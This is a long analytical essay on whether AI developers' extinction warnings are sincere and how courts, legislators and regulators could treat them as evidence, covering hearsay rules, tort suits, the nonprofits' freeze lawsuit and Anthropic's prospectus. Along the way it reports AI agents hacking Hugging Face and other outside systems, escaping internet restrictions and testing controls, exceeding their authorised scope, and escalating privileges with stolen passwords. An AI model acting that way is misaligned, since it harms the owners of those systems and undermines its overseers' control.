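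Reports also suggest that insiders are more frightened in private than in public, which would be unusual if their warnings were advertising. Coxon's claim about executives' private fears is one of these reports. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) says that its reporters talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". An employee at a leading company told Lovely that they had discussed the subject "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings", and that the concern was usually genuine. These accounts are second-hand, and some come from people who share the fear, but they agree with each other.

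The warnings grew louder again in 2026, just as both companies were preparing to sell shares. The timing fits the hype theory, but it also fits the alternative, since models at both companies had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Sean O'Kane, another TechCrunch editor, thought those incidents didn't look like packaged publicity, because they made the companies look as if they weren't fully in control of their own models.

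Amodei continued his warnings after Anthropic went public. On 30 November, two weeks after the offering, he called for the government to have the power to halt dangerous models, and the shares rose by more than 10% that day, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. His warning may not explain the rise, because the shares were recovering from a fall the week before and there was speculation about AI breakthroughs in mathematics that could weaken encryption.

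### Rules that keep out rivals

Alexander says the most popular cynical explanation is regulatory capture, the idea that big companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will write rules only big companies can afford to follow. Sacks has accused Anthropic of this, and Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made versions of the charge. According to Lovely, Yann LeCun, who championed freely downloadable models when he was at Meta, is one of its loudest promoters.

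The think tank R Street makes the charge by comparing people worried about AI safety to the "Baptists" in an old story about American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol when the shops were shut. In R Street's version, people worried about AI safety provide the moral justification, and the established companies profit. The Baptists can be sincere, so proof that Hubinger means what he says wouldn't answer this charge.

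Requiring proof of safety could plausibly favor large companies. If a safety case cost a hypothetical $20 million to prepare, it would take up 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, and 20% of the budget of one that spends $100 million. In the comments on an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport, one reader argued that the computing power needed to train a frontier model already keeps out almost everyone, so regulation would add little. Another replied that anyone with money can buy chips, but a legal department that understands AI safety rules is harder to find.

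Companies that wanted such rules could have supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, which Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would not have applied to small rivals. Google, OpenAI and Meta campaigned against it, although Altman at OpenAI and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed the costs. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

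A believer in regulatory capture can reply that companies want rules they have written themselves, which SB 1047 was not. If so, we would expect the rules they propose to be lenient. In November 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. He opposed a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and said that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points.

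Other parts of the package suit Anthropic well. It already does some of what Amodei wants to make compulsory, so new rules would cost its rivals more. He also supports three bills that would restrict exports of advanced chips and related technology, which would hold back Chinese competitors. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company, and says the response outside Anthropic has been chilly.

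Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI policy in his newsletter, thezvi, supports most of the proposals but worries that companies could comply with them only on paper. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with a later California law, SB 53, and uses a separate policy in practice. If he is right, a company could welcome a law on risk reports because the law would change little.

A rule that benefits large companies is not regulatory capture if it also protects the public, whatever the companies' motives for supporting it. Legislators can therefore address much of this objection in the bill itself, by applying the duty only above a high threshold of training cost, as SB 1047 did, and by having someone other than the companies decide what counts as enough evidence.

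### Staff and customers

Companies do benefit from recruiting people who care about safety, as Amodei himself says. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

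Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but sees a flaw. Candidates know that Anthropic wants people who fit its culture, so they may claim to have come for its safety practices when they came for other reasons. Other companies may then overestimate how much recruits care about safety.

Coxon moved for the reason Amodei describes, and his case also shows why faking concern would be a risky way to recruit. People hired because they worry about AI will notice if the company doesn't, and they can leave and say why. Coxon asked other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions". By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research.

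There is little evidence on how customers react to the warnings. Newport reports in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of the industry's claims, called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Safety-minded businesses may prefer a supplier that talks about risk, but such talk evidently puts off some consumers.

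### Distracting people from present harms

In 2023, *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Hanna and Bender made a similar case. Some critics add that technology companies benefit from the distraction because they would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than biased hiring software or the electricity their data centres use.

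In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that people can worry about only so much at once. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, others read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

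Headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines thought AI was slightly more capable of causing present harms.

In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived seriousness of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which is the result that best supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses. When they repeated the measurement with 4,800 people, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

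Five headlines can't reproduce months of news coverage, and a survey of the public reveals little about how newspapers, funders and legislators spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether institutions are distracted. A Senate committee that spends its autumn on superintelligence has less time for employment law, even if every voter still cares about both. But the distraction theory doesn't explain companies' motives well. Meta has faced as much criticism for present harms as any technology company, yet Zuckerberg wanted people to stop talking about extinction.

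### What the warnings have cost

Actions that cost money are harder to fake than statements. The table lists the main ones, along with innocent or self-serving reasons that might also explain them. Kokotajlo's case comes from Alexander, and Anthropic's delay from *The Business Times*. Axios and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's pauses, and Reuters reported the shelved release, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

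| Who and when | What they gave up | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI researcher, 2024 | Risked $2 million in shares by refusing to promise not to criticise the company | He went on to run a nonprofit that warns about AI |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks of some training of its latest models | Its agents had just hacked the AI company Hugging Face |
| Coxon, September 2026 | His unvested Anthropic shares | He kept his OpenAI shares |
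| OpenAI, September 2026 | A share listing in 2026 | The listing was already slipping |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | More training of its most capable models, and the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent had got round its internet restrictions, and the new model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | At least six weeks before starting to pretrain its next model | It announced the delay two weeks after selling shares |

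OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that it takes its incidents seriously, but weaker evidence that its leaders fear extinction. A company whose software has broken into another company has ordinary legal reasons to stop and investigate. The pauses also didn't last long. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model that it described to reporters as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model at the time.

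Anthropic's delay is more telling because the company presented it as a precaution for a model that didn't exist yet. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, he gave up nearly half of it. He may have waited to announce the delay until investors had paid, but announcing it just before the offering would have looked like marketing.

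Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to do what its mission required. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. He also reports that the developers that promised outside evaluators the same access as employees haven't fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets. If these companies feared for everyone's survival, they might be expected to accept some risk to those secrets.

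### Sincere beliefs that pay

The evidence so far weighs heavily against a deliberate hoax, but much less against the possibility that the people giving the warnings mean them and also profit from them. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are speaking in good faith, and Korosec thought many of the worried researchers and executives might be sincere too.

Investors' choices can bias what the public hears about AI even if nobody lies. Suppose that a hundred people with varied opinions about AI start companies, and investors give most of their money to founders who think AI will transform the world for good or ill. Ten years later, the surviving companies will be run by people who sincerely believe this and would have believed it without the funding.

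Seymour also points out that the danger can justify building the technology, because if AI might kill everyone, conscientious people had better build it before careless ones do. This argument helped justify founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, and Coxon heard a similar one at Anthropic. Someone who sincerely believes it will think that carrying out his company's growth plans is also the right thing to do.

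Commercial interest probably affects the remedies AI developers propose more than the warnings they give. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence does not obviously benefit the company. Amodei's view that pausing AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable" supports letting it stay in business. He may be right, but legislators should ask for better arguments when an executive recommends a remedy that lets his company keep operating.

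Newport thinks the warnings are sincere, but only because the leading companies hold an ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. The agents that cause the most worry run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safeguards, and he says Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing them with almost no effect on their projected revenue. If he's right, the profit motive explains less than critics suppose. He also thinks the warnings are wrong, because he doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

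### If the warnings are insincere

If critics are right that a developer's leaders have exaggerated the danger to raise money, advocates lose those warnings as evidence of the risk. But the leaders have also shown that they will misdescribe their own product for profit, and they can profit from telling customers that a model is safe. A legislator would then have less reason to accept that assurance without proof than if the warnings had been honest.

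A company that exaggerates the danger of its models might find it easier to prove them safe. If the danger is invented, its test results should presumably show that the models do as they are told, and the company could hand over those results.

This argument has limits. Distrust is a reason to demand the evidence that a company already holds, which is the limited burden of production that sellers of new supplement ingredients carry. To make a developer stop until it has proved its product safe, advocates still need some reason to think the product could be dangerous. If a mattress maker boasted that its mattresses could launch a sleeper through the ceiling, regulators would test one, find it harmless and perhaps fine the company for false advertising, but nobody would conclude that mattresses need a licence. One company's dishonesty also doesn't justify burdening a competitor that never exaggerated.

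The reason to act could come from what the models have done. Newport thinks the talk of superintelligence is deranged, but he still suggested that Congress might act next, because companies were giving unpredictable software powerful tools and letting it run unsupervised. He based this on the summer's break-ins, which would have been just as worrying if nobody at Anthropic had ever mentioned extinction.

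## Executives' warnings as admissions in court

Advocates who call an executive's warning an admission are borrowing from the law of evidence, where two rules are easily confused. Under the first, statements by a company's people can be used against it, whether or not they were damaging when made. Under the second, a court trusts a statement because it was damaging to the speaker. Most AI warnings fit the first rule, which does not depend on whether the statement is credible.

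Both rules are ways around the ban on hearsay. Hearsay is a statement that the speaker made outside the current trial and that a litigant offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted" (University of Iowa, *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*). Judges normally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. A chief executive's remark at a conference is hearsay if a plaintiff offers it to prove that AI is dangerous.

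### A company's own words

Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a statement "offered against an opposing party" from the ban on hearsay, according to the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay*. It covers statements that the party made itself, adopted as true or authorised someone else to make, and statements by its "agent or employee" about a matter within the scope of the job. The employee must also have made the statement while still employed, according to the commentary *Rule 801*.

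The rule has never required a statement to be reliable because, as its drafters explained in 1972, a party can hardly complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. The drafters also exempted these statements from the usual requirements that a witness have first-hand knowledge and avoid opinion. A chief executive's guess about 2036 is therefore admissible, even though it is an opinion about events he hasn't witnessed. In 2011 the rule-makers dropped the word "admissions" from the heading, since a statement can qualify without admitting anything. A company's boast that its tests catch every dangerous behaviour would qualify as easily as a warning.

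Amodei said at a public event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He ran Anthropic and the risks of AI were part of his job, so someone suing Anthropic could use the remark against it. The remark is still hearsay against Google or Meta, because he doesn't work for them. A judge hearing a case against five developers would have to consider each warning only against the company whose employee gave it.

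The table applies this rule to six of the best-known warnings. The last column addresses the question that matters under Rule 804(b)(3), which covers statements against the speaker's interest.

| Warning | Usable against the company under federal Rule 801(d)(2)? | Did it hurt the speaker when he made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman in 2015, on the end of the world | Not against OpenAI, which did not exist yet | No |
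| Altman in October 2025, agreeing that superintelligence is the greatest threat to mankind's existence | Yes, against OpenAI | Hardly |
| Musk in 2025, on a 20% chance of annihilation | Yes, against xAI, and probably against a successor that took on xAI's liabilities | Hardly |
| Amodei in 2025, on a 25% chance of a very bad outcome | Yes, against Anthropic | Doubtful |
| Hubinger in September 2026, on a chance of extinction above 10% | Probably, since alignment is his job | Perhaps a little, as it embarrassed his employer before a share sale |
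| Coxon in September 2026, on extinction by the end of the decade | No, because he had left Anthropic | Not much, as he had already resigned |

Coxon gave up the most to give his warning, and it is the only recent one that a plaintiff couldn't use as the company's own statement. He could still testify in person. Altman's 2015 remarks would be admissible if somebody sued Altman, since a person's own statements can be used against them however old they are. A teaching text from Indiana University explains that a court determines who is a party by looking at who is named in the complaint.

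These are the federal rules, but most of the AI cases of 2026 are in state courts. California's evidence code also lets a litigant use an opponent's own words, though an employee's statements generally qualify only if the company authorised the employee to speak on its behalf. A chief executive has that authority, but a research lead writing on X in a personal capacity probably doesn't. A state court in San Francisco might therefore admit Amodei's estimate and exclude Hubinger's.

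### Evidence that binds and evidence that doesn't

Lawyers call an executive's remark admitted into evidence an evidentiary admission, and the jury can believe it, discount it or ignore it. Anthropic could have Amodei testify that he gave the 25% figure to convey worry and never calculated it, or it could call an expert who thinks the risk is tiny.

A judicial admission is a formal concession within a lawsuit that binds the party making it. A company can make one by conceding a fact in its written answer to the complaint, agreeing with the other side on a list of undisputed facts, or responding "admitted" to a written request. The other side then doesn't have to prove the fact, and the company normally can't offer evidence against it.

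An AI executive's interviews, blog posts and joint statements are not judicial admissions, so anyone who says that the companies have "conceded the case" is using the word in a sense that courts don't recognise. If a plaintiff formally asked Anthropic to admit that its chief executive gave a 25% figure and that the figure is correct, its lawyers would presumably concede the first and deny the second. The company would then be bound only by the fact that he said it, which anyone with a recording could have proved. In federal court, even conceding that the figure is correct would count only in that case.

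### Statements that hurt the speaker

Advocates usually have Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence in mind (*Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*). It admits a statement that a reasonable person "would have made only if the person believed it to be true" because it was so contrary to the speaker's financial interest or so likely to expose the speaker to liability. The rationale is that people seldom tell lies that harm themselves.

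An executive's interview remark would have trouble meeting any of the rule's conditions. The speaker must be unavailable as a witness, which CounselStack's *Federal Rules of Evidence* says happens when the speaker has a privilege not to testify, refuses despite a court order, can't remember, is dead or too ill, or is absent from the trial. Amodei and Altman are alive and easy to find, so a lawyer can call them to testify.

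The statement must also have been against the speaker's interest when he made it. A vague percentage given at a conference creates little legal exposure, and if the critics who call it marketing are right, it may have helped his company. Only the speaker's own interest counts, so damage to his employer matters only to the extent that it harms him through his shares or job. California's version of the rule is broader and also covers statements that risk making the speaker an object of hatred, ridicule or social disgrace. Finally, the drafters kept the requirement of first-hand knowledge for this rule, and nobody has first-hand knowledge of a future extinction. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence meets this requirement much better than his 10% estimate, because he leads the work he was describing.

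### Splitting a warning in two

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court decided how to treat statements that are only partly against the speaker's interest. A deputy sheriff in Georgia stopped Reginald Harris's rental car and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the boot. Harris told a federal agent that the cocaine belonged to Fredel Williamson. He later changed his account of the journey but still named Williamson as the owner. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the agent repeated Harris's story to the jury, which convicted Williamson.

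Justice O'Connor held that the rule covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker. Harris hurt himself by admitting that he knew about the cocaine, but he may have helped himself by saying that it was someone else's, since a courier can expect a lighter sentence than an owner. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," she wrote. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to go through Harris's account piece by piece. Three justices would have let in more of the surrounding statements.

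Executives often warn that AI could kill people and then argue that careful companies like theirs therefore have to build it first. The first claim may hurt the company by inviting regulation and lawsuits. The second supports letting the company continue, so the company would want to make it whether or not it were true. Amodei's remark on CNN that going too slowly would leave "the wrong people" in charge of the technology is a claim of the second kind. Under *Williamson*, the admission of danger that precedes it does not make it more credible. A legislator can use this method without adopting the rest of Rule 804, by giving some credit to the claim about danger and asking for independent evidence of the claim about who should be trusted.

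Whether a statement damages the speaker can depend on context. O'Connor gave the example of a suspect who says he hid a gun in Joe's apartment. He hasn't confessed to a crime, but the statement is damaging if it leads the police to the murder weapon. Similarly, "we don't fully understand our models" sounds like scientific modesty in a research paper, but it damages the company after one of its models has broken into a hospital's computer systems.

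Companies can't easily introduce the reassuring parts of their statements themselves because, as the Indiana text notes, a party cannot use Rule 801(d)(2) to offer its own statements. If a plaintiff quotes only the alarming part, the company can ask the judge to admit more, but only what fairness requires for the jury to understand the quote. Hubinger's comment that current models pose low risk would probably qualify, since he made it alongside his estimate.

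### What the words could prove in a damages suit

Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and shuts down a hospital's computers, and patients die. If the families sue the developer for negligence, they have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that the failure caused the deaths, and what they lost.

The warnings help most with foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable developer would have expected this general kind of harm. A company whose chief executive has spent years describing AI that escapes human control can't plausibly call the escape unforeseeable. The hearsay rules hardly matter here if the families offer the remark only to show that the company had notice of the danger, not to prove that the danger was real. An outsider's warning to the company could show notice equally well.

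A warning is better evidence of notice the more specific it is, and it has to come before the harm. "AI could kill everyone" doesn't give notice that test agents will steal passwords. OpenAI's post of 26 August 2026 about the attack on Hugging Face is far more useful to a future plaintiff. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and said that agents can now work around technical controls and take "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI could not claim to be surprised by a similar escape after that date.

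These warnings may also support punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are awarded on top of compensation. In California, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must be personally involved, so it matters that a chief executive gave the warning. But a company can know about a risk without disregarding it. One that warned, spent heavily on safeguards and still failed has a much better defence than one that warned and did nothing.

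An interview remark cannot show what was wrong with the particular model or that the fault caused the deaths. The families would need logs, test results and expert witnesses for that. California law would help them if a court were willing to treat an AI model as a product. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a worker injured on a high-lift loader, the California Supreme Court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. The court ruled this way partly because the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. Existing law can therefore require a manufacturer to prove its design acceptable, but only after the injured person has shown causation, and a chief executive's fears have no bearing on that.

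Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks ordinary negligence law is poorly suited to AI catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts will look for a specific precaution the developer skipped, and are unlikely to ask whether anyone should have deployed the system at all, given how little researchers know about aligning it. He wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that the developer is liable for the harm however careful it was.

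Insiders' statements would matter more under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities than under negligence. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the leading modern summary of American tort law, calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and carries a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Anthropic's head of alignment research came close to saying that reasonable care won't be enough when he said that nobody there has a plan for aligning superintelligence. But superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and a court would be judging a current system.

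Weil's other proposal addresses the fact that nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. A developer that can be sued only for smaller accidents has too little reason to guard against the largest one, so he would let juries add punitive damages in smaller cases, without proof of malice, to reflect the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct risked. Suppose, for illustration, that a deployment had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe that a jury values at $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 million. If the deployment also had a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident small enough to litigate, punitive damages would have to be $100 million per accident for the developer to pay that expected cost on average.

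Here an executive's p(doom) could be one of the figures used to calculate damages. A probability ten times as high would make the award ten times as large, so the award would depend heavily on which forecaster the jury believed. Defendants would call their own forecasters, some of whom would honestly give a number close to zero.

### The suit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court to stop them building more capable AI. The suit, first reported in the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026), relies on incidents in which AI systems attacked outside computers and on the companies' own statements about the danger. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed it on behalf of the Irreplaceable Education Fund,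 Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

The California nonprofits ask for two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day of filing. The other would bar them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

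The suit isn't about damages. It invokes California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful or unfair business practices and lets private plaintiffs seek court orders and the return of money. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
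- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their own developers could lose control of

The plaintiffs also call the conduct a public nuisance, and they cite a California statute that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, which is probably why the Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023.

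The introduction to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, Amodei's 25% estimate, Musk on "summoning the demon" and "civilization destruction", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Zuckerberg on keeping control of superintelligence. It also cites a sentence from Anthropic's share prospectus about harm too large for the insurance industry to cover, which almost exactly matches Weil's category of uninsurable risk.

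Several of these quotations would be weaker at trial than they look. The plaintiffs call Altman OpenAI's "now-CEO", which concedes that he wasn't its chief executive in 2015, and they take his quotation from a Stanford article published nine years later. They would do better with his one-word answer of October 2025. Musk spoke of the demon in 2014, long before he had an AI company, and his April 2023 remark came three months before he announced xAI. The plaintiffs follow Amodei's 25% estimate, from 2025, with his concern about a large-scale biological attack, which they take from a July 2023 news report. He didn't say how much of the 25% was about biology.

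The introduction also claims that the defendants as a group "assign terrifying and intolerably high odds" to outcomes that include everyone's death. The public record supports this for people at Anthropic and xAI, but Zuckerberg's statement that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns" includes no odds.

None of that defeats the complaint at this stage, because a complaint contains allegations and the plaintiffs don't yet need admissible evidence. They also don't rely on the defendants' word alone to show the danger. They write that "Defendants are not wrong" and that science and independent experts support them. The warnings matter mainly for showing that the companies knew of the danger. Platkin's public nuisance theory, quoted in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*, is that the companies are "knowingly" developing systems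 that pose catastrophic risk.

The request for a freeze is the hard part of the plaintiffs' case. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems substantial but says it does not prove that a court has the power to suspend a whole category of technology. He also notes that the plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding of a system as inability to control it. But doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and regulators manage the risk by testing. Attorneys are cautious about suing to stop AI, judging by the Law360 headline *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast*.

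Much may depend on how a judge treats a small chance of an enormous harm. In federal court, a plaintiff who wants an order before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, and the Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that a possibility isn't enough. Hubinger's 10% would fail that test if extinction were the only harm. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, so a small chance of an enormous harm could carry more weight there. The hacking incidents would help the plaintiff under either test, because they have already happened and could easily happen again.

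By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters.

### Suits about what the systems have done

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own case against OpenAI in the same court. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. This is his best admission. Unlike the executives' warnings, it describes events in OpenAI's own laboratories, which the company is in the best position to know about, and it can be understood without a theory of superintelligence. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cautions that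 these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Even this admission is limited as proof of notice. If OpenAI counted the incidents after July, the count is evidence that they happened but not of what its managers knew before the July attack on Hugging Face. Bonta also cites a June incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal. If OpenAI knew about it at the time, that would be much better evidence that the attack was foreseeable.

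OpenAI's public defence may help its opponents. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state was singling out OpenAI for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". This is a fair complaint about being the only defendant, but it is also an authorised statement that the whole industry knew about the problem, and Bonta has to show that the company should have foreseen it.

He wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements to the public. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that such a suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because a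 court can compel a company to hand over documents. That account could be more useful than any quotation from an executive to a legislature debating whether to require proof of safety.

A court could impose something like affirmative safety on a single company. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, and according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they want an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Under that order, OpenAI would have to show that the models are aligned. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November. The states' complaints are mostly about chatbots that coached users to harm themselves or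 others, though, so a judge could well decide that an executive's view of extinction is irrelevant. Judges can also exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value, and a prediction that everyone will die is especially likely to frighten a jury.

Tanaka (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*, reports a suit from the other direction, in which four subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down AI progress. This is one of the few settings where one developer's words might count against another, because Rule 801(d)(2) also covers statements a co-conspirator makes during a conspiracy and to advance it. The subscribers would first need evidence of an agreement beyond the statements themselves.

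### Legislatures and agencies

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern "proceedings in the courts of the United States", in the older wording reproduced in Open Casebook's *Hearsay*. The Rules don't bind Congress, so a Senate committee can read out an anonymous blog post. Federal agencies have almost as much freedom, since the Administrative Procedure Act lets them receive any oral or documentary evidence and requires them to exclude only what is irrelevant, immaterial or repetitive. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), a dispute over disability benefits, the Supreme Court let an agency rely on written reports by doctors who never testified, even though the claimant's own doctor testified in person and disagreed with them.

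An advocate addressing lawmakers therefore gains nothing by showing that a warning would get past the hearsay rule, because the committee would have heard it anyway. The advocate can still use the courtroom advice about weight, which is to split a mixed statement in two, check whether the words really went against the speaker's interests, and prefer a report of what happened in the laboratory to a forecast.

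None of these rules determines who has the burden of proof. The same section of the Administrative Procedure Act that frees agencies from the hearsay rule puts that burden on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise. If Congress gave an agency the power to halt dangerous training runs, the agency would be the proponent and would have to prove the danger. If Congress instead banned large training runs without a licence, a developer applying for one would be the proponent and would have to make the case for its own safety. Amodei's 25% estimate could be in the file in both cases and would be equally good evidence.

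## Extinction warnings in share prospectuses

Anthropic gave its most formal warning of catastrophe on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its sale of shares. A prospectus describes a company's finances, ownership, plans and risks to potential investors. In the United States it is the main part of a registration statement, or S-1, which the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) describes a typical S-1 as partly a box-ticking exercise and partly a sales pitch.

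Lawyers and bankers spend months reviewing a prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had given the SEC a confidential draft, and the version it published nearly five months later was still preliminary and had no share price. When a columnist then asked the company about it, Anthropic declined to comment because of "quiet period" rules, which restrict what a company can say while it is selling shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

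### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's warning about extinction is milder than the headlines suggested. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as writing that people inside and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers failed to use appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The risk would be greatest if the systems were misused, weaponised or copied, or if they had a high degree of autonomy.

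Anthropic reported a concern about future systems built without enough care, but did not say it shared that concern. Hubinger had written in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and downplayed the danger quite a lot.

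No published account mentions a probability in the filing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's range of 10 to 25% as a figure he had stated elsewhere.

Anthropic was more direct about its own work. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports its warning that model capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. The company also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information.

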